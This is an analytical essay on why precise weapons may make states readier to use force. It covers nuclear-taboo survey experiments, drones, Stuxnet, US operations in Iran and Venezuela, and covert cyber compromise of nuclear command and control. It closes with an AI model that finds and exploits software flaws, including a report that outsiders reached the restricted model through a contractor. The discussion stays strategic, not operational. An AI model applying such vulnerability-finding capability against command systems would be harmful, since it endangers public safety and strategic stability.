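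How much more readily states would use precise weapons depends on what has kept nuclear weapons unused. If people object to nuclear weapons as such, the objection applies to a small nuclear weapon but not to a precise conventional weapon or a cyberattack. If they fear retaliation, even a very precise attack can be too dangerous against a rival able to hit back. If they mainly object to killing civilians, precision should make a big difference for any kind of weapon.

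### Moral aversion or fear of the consequences

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Many American officials agreed. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) attributes the failure of this prediction to a nuclear taboo, which she defines as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. It grew out of the moral principles that armies should spare civilians and avoid excessive destruction. But it covers every nuclear weapon, including small ones that might satisfy both principles, because people think any use would cross a line and lead to unimaginable consequences.

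A sceptic could explain the nuclear taboo as ordinary prudence, since nuclear powers needed an obvious place to stop and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was the most obvious one available. Tannenwald replies that the line was not obvious in the 1950s, when the US government resisted any ban because it wanted to rely on nuclear weapons for security. The pressure for a taboo came from the antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb. The stalemate between the superpowers began to contribute only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. This timing is decent evidence that fear of Soviet retaliation alone did not create the taboo.

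It is harder to show that the taboo changed decisions. In her book *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald examines Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. During the Gulf War, Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had his staff work out what it would take to damage one Iraqi division with nuclear weapons. He recalled in his memoirs that it would have taken a considerable number of small ones, and that the result unnerved him. He had both a military and a moral reason not to use them, so it is hard to tell how much the taboo mattered. Most of the historical cases have this problem, which is why researchers turned to experiments.

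*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) surveyed Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda, varying how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better at destroying an important target. Most opponents of nuclear use seemed worried about setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. The paper concluded that the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons was too weak to be called a taboo.

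Sagan and Valentino then ran a harsher test for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a news story about an imaginary war. Iran had attacked a US warship, Congress had declared war, and the president could either send troops to Tehran, where perhaps 20,000 Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. According to Stanford University's summary of the study (2017), 60 per cent approved of a strike that would kill 2 million civilians. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported Sagan as saying that support was about the same when the bomb would kill 100,000.

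Killing twenty times as many people made no measurable difference to approval of the nuclear strike. This weakens the idea that precise weapons are tempting because they spare civilians, since these respondents hardly seem to have taken foreign civilian deaths into account. They cared a lot about American soldiers. In another version of the scenario, a conventional bombing campaign would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and even more people approved of that than of the nuclear strike, so respondents had a modest aversion to the nuclear weapon itself.

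*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger experiment based on the same scenario, with 2,957 Americans recruited online in 2024, split evenly between men and women and almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers varied the expected American troop deaths from 100 to 40,000 and left them out of one version. The strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranians. Opposition to the bomb weakened as expected troop deaths rose, but even 100 expected American deaths produced significant support for the larger strike.

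In the same experiment, bombing that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero got more support than bombing that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 lives. A drone or a cyberattack usually puts none of the attacker's own people at risk, so its appeal may go beyond the number of lives it saves. The researchers also showed people the smaller and the larger nuclear strike side by side, and found that some who would otherwise be appalled by the smaller one may accept it as a lesser evil. Officials who list a precise strike next to a terrible one in a president's options could unintentionally have the same effect.

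Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) challenged these experiments in *The Stopping Power of Norms*. They repeated a key question from the Iran study with variations and concluded that most Americans would probably oppose deliberately attacking civilians in real life. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, people were much less likely to approve of striking a city if the researchers first asked them to think about law and ethics. A later article, *Breaking Bad*, argues that the design of such surveys primes Americans to endorse war crimes. The two research teams continued the debate in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, which also says that both want such norms strengthened.

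The criticism is fair, but it is hard to know which version of the survey is closer to a real decision. A president would hear from lawyers, but also from generals and angry members of Congress. In 2025 Sagan and Valentino published an experiment in which respondents heard paired arguments for and against nuclear use. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that most arguments lost their effect once people heard the reply. The warning that American use would encourage others to use nuclear weapons kept its effect, while legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. Experiments by Koch and Wells, summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, also found less support for a nuclear strike when people read about an explicit risk of retaliation or were given vivid descriptions of what the weapons do.

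People's answers also depend on how general the question is. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 per cent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. That is hard to reconcile with 60 per cent approving of one in the Iran story, unless many people sincerely hold the principle but drop it when they imagine American soldiers dying. Soldiers may be more reluctant. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 750 veterans and serving personnel, in which 44 per cent said they would obey an order to take part in a nuclear bombing of a civilian city and 42 per cent said they would refuse. Carpenter thinks the survey suggests that the taboo may be getting stronger.

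Foreign opinion may be a smaller obstacle than governments have assumed. Schwartz (2024) points out that NSC 68, the American strategy paper of 1950, predicted that using nuclear weapons would provoke a worse reaction abroad than at home. In experiments in the United States and India that he described in Lawfare, people were no less willing to support a nuclear attack by a friendly country than one by their own. Between 37 and 54 per cent approved of the friendly country's attack. However, none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear a nuclear war.

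Together, the surveys suggest that fear of the consequences restrains the public more than moral aversion does. Leaders may differ, and no survey reproduces the pressure they would be under. Small nuclear weapons would be a good test of which motive matters more, since they would kill fewer people but still break the taboo. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have estimated that an American attack on China's missile silos with large warheads would kill three to four million people, and that accurate low-yield weapons might cut this to as few as 700. General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, said in a 2017 interview that such precision could make the weapons more usable. Nobody has used one, but that proves little so far. In a survey experiment in Russia, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty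 area, so some people object to using a nuclear weapon even when it kills nobody.

A precise conventional weapon or a cyberattack avoids that objection and, against a weak opponent, carries little risk of retaliation. The survey evidence therefore supports the idea that states would use such weapons more readily, although it suggests that the safety of the attacker's own people matters more than that of foreign civilians.

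### Wars with precise weapons

The United States has had a large lead in precise conventional weapons since the end of the Cold War. Guided weapons made up about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles its aircraft used in the Gulf War of 1991, and about two thirds in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The country was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War, according to the political scientist Nuno Monteiro in *Unrest Assured* (2011), including wars in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

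We cannot attribute all of this to precision. Monteiro's explanation is that the United States had become the only great power, so weaker states that defied it had no strong protector and nobody could punish it much for attacking them. The Soviet collapse removed the main source of retaliation while guided bombs were reducing civilian deaths, so we cannot tell from the record how many of these wars the United States would have fought with older bombs. Both changes fit the argument that states use force more readily when its consequences are less severe. But a state that led in AI and faced nuclear-armed rivals would have precise weapons and still risk retaliation.

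Precision also changed what people thought acceptable. Goddard and Larkin, political scientists who studied the history, think the American air forces' commitment to precision bombing helped make sparing civilians the main standard for judging air power. They do not think moral concern for civilians led the air forces to adopt precision bombing. This standard restrains indiscriminate bombing, but it also gives a government a respectable argument for a strike that meets it, which matters if the government would otherwise not have struck at all.

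Drones are probably the clearest case of a precise weapon being used frequently. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 430 American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018. Pakistan was formally an American ally for most of that time, and the United States seems very unlikely to have sent bombers or infantry across its border that often. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke reported experiments in which Americans were more willing to support an operation that used drones than one that sent ground troops. The comparison doesn't isolate precision, because drone strikes also keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger. Given the Iran surveys, that safety may be most of their appeal.

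Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) describes crisis games in which an opponent shot down an aircraft belonging to the players, who were national security professionals. The players were more restrained when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew. President Trump showed similar restraint in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. He called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the 150 deaths he expected would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones may therefore make it easier both to start a confrontation and to stop one. Secret weapons may encourage boldness without the restraint, since teams that held a secret cyber exploit in other wargames acted more aggressively.

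### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took effect only when it found industrial controllers connected to the particular kinds of motor equipment used there. It then made the plant's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, run too fast or too slowly while sending normal readings to the operators. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

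*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* refers to allegations that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet together. Neither government acknowledged doing so. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that President George W. Bush had started the programme and President Obama had sped it up, and that American officials hoped in part to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. If that is right, the sabotage replaced bombing, which would have destroyed more centrifuges but also killed people and invited attacks on American forces in the region.

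The sabotage did some harm. The software escaped from Natanz and infected around 100,000 computers worldwide, though it damaged very few of them. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013, which many analysts saw as retaliation. Nobody is known to have died, and no war followed. The benefit was also limited, because Iran replaced the broken machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before. In 2008, either sabotage or bombing would only have delayed Iran's program, but sabotage could do so with less harm and less risk of war.

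### Iran and Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

In Operation Midnight Hammer in June 2025, US B-2 bombers dropped heavy penetrating bombs on the underground plant at Fordow and on Natanz, and a US submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the US government acknowledged using cyber capabilities as well. Officials kept the details secret, so the public does not know what the cyber capabilities did or whether the bombing would have failed without them.

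The strikes drew little immediate backlash. Iran responded with what a University of Maryland poll report called a symbolic attack on an American base in Qatar, and Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cited a Reagan Institute survey in which 60 per cent of Americans supported the strikes, including 83 per cent of Republicans and 39 per cent of Democrats. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran's nuclear programme was vulnerable to attack because the country was close to a bomb but did not have one, although its enemies had to consider that an attack might push it into building one.

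The effect of the strikes is less clear. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from months to about two years. International inspectors could not confirm the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had before the attack. Only 30 per cent of Americans in the University of Maryland poll thought the bombing had made Iran less likely to get nuclear weapons.

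The January 2026 operation in Venezuela had a narrower aim. American aircraft struck military sites around Caracas while special forces seized the president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. The US government acknowledged using cyber capabilities here too, and Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas. That remark is weak evidence for a cyberattack on the power grid, since bombs can also cut electricity. Although its aim was narrow, the raid was deadly. Cuba said that 32 of its military and security personnel had died. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days, and much of his government stayed in place.

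In both operations, a strong state used precise force against an opponent that could do little in return, which fits the cost argument well. But both were also carried out for reasons that had little to do with precision, and there is no public evidence in either case that the cyber support made the government more willing to attack. The support may only have made it safer to carry out an operation that Trump had already decided on.

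In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran again, and this time the consequences were much worse. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and American petrol prices rose. The University of Maryland's *War with No Rally* (2026) reviews polls from the first two months and finds none of the surge in support that presidents often get at the start of a war. In a New York Times/Siena poll from May, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *American Public Opinion Toward War with Iran*, 64 per cent called the decision to go to war wrong. Half thought the war would not eliminate Iran's nuclear programme, while 40 per cent thought it would.

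Americans still preferred more limited force. An AP-NORC poll found that 62 per cent opposed sending ground troops to Iran. Fewer opposed airstrikes on military targets or Iranian leaders, but only about a third supported them. Precision seems to have reduced political opposition to the war, though opposition remained substantial.

### Fewer deaths and more attacks

A defender of precise weapons can point out that some of these attacks replaced something worse. Stuxnet may have postponed an Israeli air campaign. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that accurate long-range conventional missiles give leaders options that do not cross the nuclear threshold. Sagan has proposed a rule under which the United States would use a nuclear weapon only against military targets that advanced conventional weapons could not destroy. If a leader is going to attack anyway, an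 attack that kills ten people is better than one that kills ten thousand.

Precise attacks may also be less likely to escalate, as Lin-Greenberg's games suggest for the loss of drones. But a lower risk per attack can still mean a higher overall risk if there are enough attacks. Suppose each precise attack has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a major escalation. Twenty such attacks would then have about a 33 per cent chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). That is a higher risk than a single destructive attack with a 20 per cent chance of escalation, whereas five precise attacks would carry a risk of only about 10 per cent. The overall risk therefore depends partly on how many attacks a precise weapon adds for each destructive one it prevents.

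The 2 per cent figure is an illustration, and for some uses it is much too high. If each drone strike in Pakistan had carried that risk, the 430 strikes would almost certainly have led to a major war, and none did. The true risk was probably below 1 per cent per strike. But Pakistan's government privately tolerated many of the strikes and did not want to fight the United States. An attack on Chinese or Russian forces could easily carry a risk above 2 per cent.

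The assumption of independence is also doubtful. After a few attacks with little retaliation, a leader may conclude that the next one will be safe too, while the victim may conclude that it has to respond more strongly. Iran's response in 2025 was a poor predictor of its response in 2026. But rivals that survive several small confrontations may learn each other's limits, which would reduce the risk over time.

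A perfectly careful government would count the risk of escalation against every attack. If it put the loss from a major escalation at 100 on the scale used earlier, a 2 per cent chance would add 2 to the attack's expected loss, and an attack with an expected benefit of 7 could still be worthwhile. If the escalation might become a nuclear war, a loss of 1,000 might be more realistic, and the same 2 per cent chance would add 20, making the attack a bad idea. But officials may round 2 per cent down to zero because previous attacks went well, and they may leave out the losses that other countries would suffer.

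Precise force also often fails to settle the dispute that led to it. The United States brought down the Taliban government in about two months in 2001, but it fought in Afghanistan for twenty years and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. US forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then faced years of insurgency. In one exception, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, and Yugoslav forces left Kosovo, although diplomatic pressure from Russia and the threat of a ground invasion probably helped.

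A government that expects precise attacks to fail should make fewer of them, but it may not expect failure. Attacks on targets such as centrifuges and air defences usually produce quick and visible results, while the political disappointment comes later and is easier to blame on something else. A partial success can also be a reason to attack again. The United States or its allies sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme and later bombed it, and the problem remained after both.

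### Which uses of AI fit the argument

Some military uses of AI clearly make attacks more precise. AI can help a drone recognise a particular type of missile launcher, help analysts find one commander in a mass of intercepted calls, or find a weakness in a single military network and write software to exploit it. A state with a large lead in such systems could expect a high chance of success and few deaths on either side. If those expectations make states readier to use force, the state should be tempted to use these systems quite often against rivals that can't retaliate effectively.

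Other uses of AI would be about as indiscriminate as nuclear weapons. The worst case is probably a pathogen designed with the help of AI, which could spread back to the state that released it. Software that spread by itself and shut down power, water and hospitals across a country would also kill large numbers of civilians. A smaller example is NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine in 2017 that spread to companies around the world and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. People also object to some non-nuclear attacks. In the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026), 55 per cent of respondents said that striking electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians would be morally unacceptable.

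The same technology can often be used for either kind of attack. An intruder with access to a power company's network might cut power to one air base or an entire region. AI can also increase the number of targets so much that the total harm is enormous even when each strike is precise. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that an Israeli army system called Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army disputed the magazine's account of how it used the system. If the report is right, software for choosing individual targets contributed to one of the most destructive bombing campaigns of recent decades.

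A leader's decision to use a weapon depends on how precise the leader believes it is, and that belief may be too optimistic. AI systems can fail because an enemy has tampered with their training data, or because the data didn't resemble the battlefield. If commanders trust a system that misidentifies one target in ten, they will underestimate the harm when deciding to attack.

Attacks on nuclear command and control are the most dangerous use, although they could initially kill fewer people than almost any other attack on this list. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the concern that an attacker using non-nuclear means might expect the victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons, even if its nuclear forces were badly damaged. The attacker would then expect little direct harm, a tolerable risk of retaliation and a very large benefit. But the victim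 might believe that the attacker was starting to disarm it, and launch its remaining nuclear weapons.

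## How covert compromise weakens confidence before any attack

Covert compromise means secret access to a rival's defensive or command systems, obtained before any attack. Even if the intruder never uses this access, a government that suspects an intrusion can't be sure that its radars would report incoming missiles, or that its missile crews would receive an order to fire back. It may change how it runs its nuclear forces, and some of those changes make an accidental or mistaken nuclear war more likely.

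### Countable missiles and hidden access

The Soviet Union was secretive, yet it drove its nuclear missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let American satellites photograph its submarine bases. It could do this without weakening its deterrent because a rival that knows how many missiles a country has still cannot stop them all, and a single one can destroy a capital. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that this openness helped keep the peace because it gave both superpowers roughly the same picture of what a war would do to them. They draw on a theory that wars often start when two governments expect different results from fighting, so each holds out for terms the other won't accept.

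Secret access to a computer network is much better for winning a war than for preventing one with a threat, because an intruder who proves it is inside shows the defenders where to look, and they can usually lock it out. The Stuxnet software took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it relied on within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay see the same problem at Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn the United States of what it could do to the Pacific Fleet, because the Americans would have dispersed the ships.

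Suppose A and B both believe that B has a 95 per cent chance of being able to launch its missiles after an attack. A then gets into B's command network and concludes that the real chance is now 30 per cent, while B still believes it is 95. When the two quarrel over an island, B expects A to back down, as A might have done the year before. A now sees much less reason to back down, but cannot explain why without losing its access to the network. They would be more likely to reach a compromise if they both believed the same figure, whether 95 or 30. Allies can make the dispute worse, because B's allies may take risks while trusting a nuclear guarantee that is no longer reliable, and A's allies may be alarmed by A's unexplained boldness.

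The result also depends on whether the target notices anything and whether it can repair the damage in time. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the combinations for a crisis in which each side is trying to make the other back down:

| What the target finds | An intruder has access | There is no intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War is more likely, because only one side knows the real balance | Ordinary deterrence |
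| Signs of an intrusion it cannot fix in time | It gives way, or fires while it still can | The same, although the fear is groundless |
| Signs of an intrusion, which it fixes | The balance is restored, but hostility grows | Hostility grows over a false alarm |

In the right-hand column, a faulty intrusion alarm or a rival's bluff can do much of the same harm as a real intrusion. Even a real intrusion is hard to interpret, because spying on a command network looks much like preparing to disable it.

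Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest between unequal states, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state will almost certainly seek access to the weaker one's systems as insurance in case deterrence fails, and the weaker state is less able to notice. However, they describe the danger as adding only slightly to a risk that is already tiny.

Their argument assumes that the intruder can be confident in its own capability. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses how hard it is to get remote access to nuclear command and control and keep covert control of it. Engineers can test a nuclear weapon design on an instrumented range, but almost every cyber operation has to be built for one particular target, and even the best hackers make mistakes. An intruder might therefore be nearly as uncertain as its victim. If its leaders understand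 this uncertainty, they should be cautious, but the wargame players mentioned earlier who held a secret exploit were not.

### What states reveal and what they hide

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. According to Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could duplicate or that its rival would struggle to counter, and it hides one that is unique and easy to counter.

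Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives examples of both. After Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The release exposed only one of many ways of listening in, and the Soviet air defence forces were too resistant to change to overhaul their communications quickly. By contrast, the administration kept secret CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and may have done so a few years later.

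The evidence for CANOPY WING comes from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, reportedly from a source inside NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay say these described blocking Soviet communications just before an attack, to make a counterattack impossible, and using simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. The details are sketchy, and the documents do not show that any of this would have worked. The evidence is more reliable on how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, reacted. Lindsay reports that its officials said the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

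The United States first hid its ability to track Soviet submarines and later revealed it. Long explained the case on the podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021). In the 1960s the US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because it expected the Soviets to find a remedy. John Walker, a spy who worked in US Navy communications, gave the secret away. The Soviet Union responded by building longer-range missiles and keeping its submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of this ability, and its admirals talked about it in Congress because they had become confident that Soviet shipyards could not build truly quiet submarines even if they knew they needed to.

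Walker's spying also covertly compromised American communications. For about 17 years, until his arrest in 1985, he sold the Soviet Union keys to the navy's cipher machines. The Americans did not know, and the two countries went through several tense periods without a war. This is only weak evidence against the most pessimistic box in the table, because reading messages is different from stopping them, and the Soviets had no reason to think that Walker had taken away America's ability to retaliate.

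A state could try to gain the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by announcing what it can do and keeping the method secret. Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, recommends something close to this, but adds that forces who never get to practise with a very secret weapon may use it badly. A rival also has little reason to believe a bare announcement. The United States seems to have managed it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false information about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no sign of a Soviet countermeasure. But unlike a stealth aircraft, which still exists once the enemy knows about it, an intruder's access may vanish the day the defenders find it.

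Revealing access during a crisis may also win only a temporary concession, Long says, because the rival can repair its systems and reopen the dispute two years later. He thinks revealing access is more useful in peacetime, when a state can lock in its gains. Secrecy can also leave a government confused about its own strength. So few American officials have clearance for all the relevant programmes that players in classified wargames have to take some capabilities on trust. One wargamer called these "magic pixie dust". In a real crisis, a president's diplomats could be bargaining without knowing about an intrusion that the generals were counting on.

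### Why suspicion matters long before an attack makes sense

Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, A would gain 10 from a surprise attack and lose 1,000 if B retaliated with nuclear weapons. If the chance of retaliation is 1 per cent, A's expected loss is 10, which cancels the gain. A would therefore have to be more than 99 per cent sure of disabling B's entire response for the attack to be worthwhile.

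B, by contrast, wants to be at least 90 per cent sure that it could retaliate. For simplicity, we assume that B's forces would certainly work if nobody had tampered with them and would certainly fail if A had. B's assurance then drops below 90 per cent, and B starts to react, as soon as it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that A has tampered with its forces. A, however, needs 99 per cent confidence to attack. Between these two levels, B may be rearranging its nuclear forces in alarm even though it would be reckless for A to attack.

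B's demand for 90 per cent is cautious but not unreasonable, even though a 2 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter A. B cannot see how A weighs gains and losses, and this can change in a crisis. If A comes to believe there is a 30 per cent chance that B is about to launch a strike costing A 1,000, attacking first would also spare A an expected loss of 300. A would then gain 310 from attacking, and deterring it would take a 31 per cent chance of retaliation instead of 1 per cent. B also has to persuade its allies and its own generals. But some of the things B does to restore its assurance could look to A like preparations for a strike, and so push A towards attacking.

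Braden Soper of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, derived A's side of this more formally. The model in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Soper, 2017) is a game of chicken in which each of two states stands firm or submits. If both stand firm, both launch, but each may be able to disable the other's launch first. Let *w* be the value of winning, *c* the value if both submit, *s* the value of submitting alone and *d* the value of nuclear war. A state's disabling ability changes the game only if its chance of working is above

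*p*\* = 1 / (1 + (*w* − *c*)/(*s* − *d*)).

If winning is worth 10 more than compromise, and submitting is worth 1,000 more than nuclear war, *p*\* is about 99 per cent. It is still about 91 per cent if submitting is worth only 100 more than war. If only one state is above its threshold, it does best to stand firm whatever its rival does, so the rival does best to submit. Below the threshold, a disabling ability may not lower the risk of a full nuclear exchange. In the equilibrium where both states choose partly at random, the state whose launch might fail stands firm more often, which exactly cancels the reduction in risk.

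The simplest version of Soper's game assumes that each side knows how good the other's disabling ability is, but secrecy prevents this. When Soper drops the assumption, a state without a strong disabling ability may still stand firm because it thinks its rival probably lacks one too. If it is wrong, both stand firm and collide, as Gartzke and Lindsay feared.

Such a collision is dangerous even if neither side decides to attack. In the island example, B has a 30 per cent chance of retaliating, which is far more than enough to make a calculated attack irrational in normal times. The risk is that both governments refuse to back down while their forces are on alert and one government is misinformed.

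### What a suspicious government does

According to Lindsay, a nuclear command system must meet two conflicting demands. Its weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. A government that fears an intruder will block its orders has reason to strengthen the "always" side. If it fears that an intruder will forge orders, it has reason to strengthen the "never" side with more locks and checks. A government with only vague suspicions may not know which side to strengthen.

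Dispersal is the most familiar reaction. The government sends mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons and more submarines to sea, in case the intruder has learned where they are. This makes the weapons harder to find but more dependent on radio links, which the government may no longer trust. Foreign intelligence services will notice the movement without being able to see the motive for it.

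A government can also raise its alert level so that crews could fire within minutes. This would give an intruder less time to interfere, but it also leaves less time to recognise a mistake. The American warning centre NORAD has received false reports of missile launches because of faulty computer parts and loose circuits, and once because someone loaded a nuclear war training tape into the live system. Each time, its officers worked out that there was no attack.

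Officers who suspect that an intruder has compromised their warning system are more likely to read an ordinary failure as a sign of attack. Suppose a warning satellite goes silent on 1 per cent of days for innocent reasons, and would certainly go silent on the day of an attack. If officers think there is a one in 10,000 chance of attack that day, a silent satellite raises their estimate to only about 1 per cent. If they already suspect an intruder during a crisis and put the chance of attack at 1 per cent, the same silence raises it to about 50 per cent. The satellite is as reliable as before, but the officers now have more reason to attribute its silence to an attack.

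Predelegation addresses the fear of losing contact by giving lower commanders authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from him. Britain's missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. An attacker gains less by cutting communications when commanders already have their instructions. But predelegation also lets more people start a nuclear war, possibly on bad information.

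The Soviet Union went furthest, with a system called Perimeter. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was meant to work. Soviet leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the decision to retaliate would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the firing order to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the one that entered service in 1985 kept those officers in the chain. Work on Perimeter had begun in the 1970s, so CANOPY WING cannot have been the original reason for it, and the general fear of an attack that killed the leaders and cut off their orders was enough to motivate it.

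Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether a warning was real, since their death would not prevent retaliation. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it did nothing to discourage an American attack on Soviet command posts. Perimeter also relied on its own sensors and communications, which a government worried about intruders would have to worry about as well. A false reading would be more dangerous there than in a system with more people and more time to check it.

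Keeping or returning to older equipment is the least alarming reaction. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in the system that sends orders to its missile forces until 2019, and some officers thought the system's age protected it, since it had no connection to the internet. In 2013, after Edward Snowden exposed American electronic spying, the agency that guards Russia's leaders ordered 20 electric typewriters. Neither measure looks like preparation for war. But in 2015 Admiral Cecil Haney, the commander of American nuclear forces, told Congress that the risk of failure was growing as the command system aged.

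### AI models that find software flaws

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because hackers could use it. Logan Graham, who led the team testing its dangers, told Axios (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026) that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human specialists would struggle to find. It could also write the software to exploit them. Anthropic's last public model had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The company gave more than 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first.

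OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that outsiders got access to the restricted model through a contractor. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks, was reportedly using the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that it was unclear whether any part of the government had used the model for attacks.

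Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos took only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. In a joint test with intelligence agencies, the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The journalist Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*.

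The official's version is safer to rely on, because Warner was relaying a conversation while arguing for compulsory testing of AI models. The NSA declined to comment. Neither version mentions nuclear command and control, and "classified systems" includes many ordinary office networks.

Disabling a nuclear command system is much harder than finding flaws in an office network, or even breaking into one. An intruder would have to get in, stay hidden for months and shut the system down at a chosen moment, and a single alarm could ruin the operation.

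The pace of improvement probably unsettles a trailing state more than any one result. Anthropic's figures suggest that Mythos Preview could find many times more flaws than the company's last public model. A trailing state has to estimate what the leading state's unreleased models can do now from what public models did a year earlier.

A state can also have reason to suspect a compromise without any sign of an intrusion. Suppose American officials told their agencies to quickly replace a widely used encryption method, without saying why. An officer in charge of military communications in Moscow or Beijing might infer that the United States knew of a weakness in the method, but would not know what the weakness was or whether their own ciphers shared it.

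Mythos has already caused alarm in China's security industry. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a conference in Beijing in June that the model was a "cyber nuclear weapon" that could not be left solely in others' hands. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports Zhou's complaint that American organisations could use it to search Chinese systems for flaws while Chinese organisations had no access to it. He wanted a Chinese equivalent to provide "reciprocal strategic deterrence", like that between nuclear powers.

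Zhou sells security software and was not speaking for the Chinese government. His complaint about exclusion is fair, but his nuclear comparison is weaker. China can deter with missiles because it can show them, but revealing its access to American networks would risk losing that access. A Chinese Mythos would be more useful for finding and repairing flaws in China's own systems than for deterrence. Those repairs would reduce China's suspicion directly, without requiring the United States to believe any threat.

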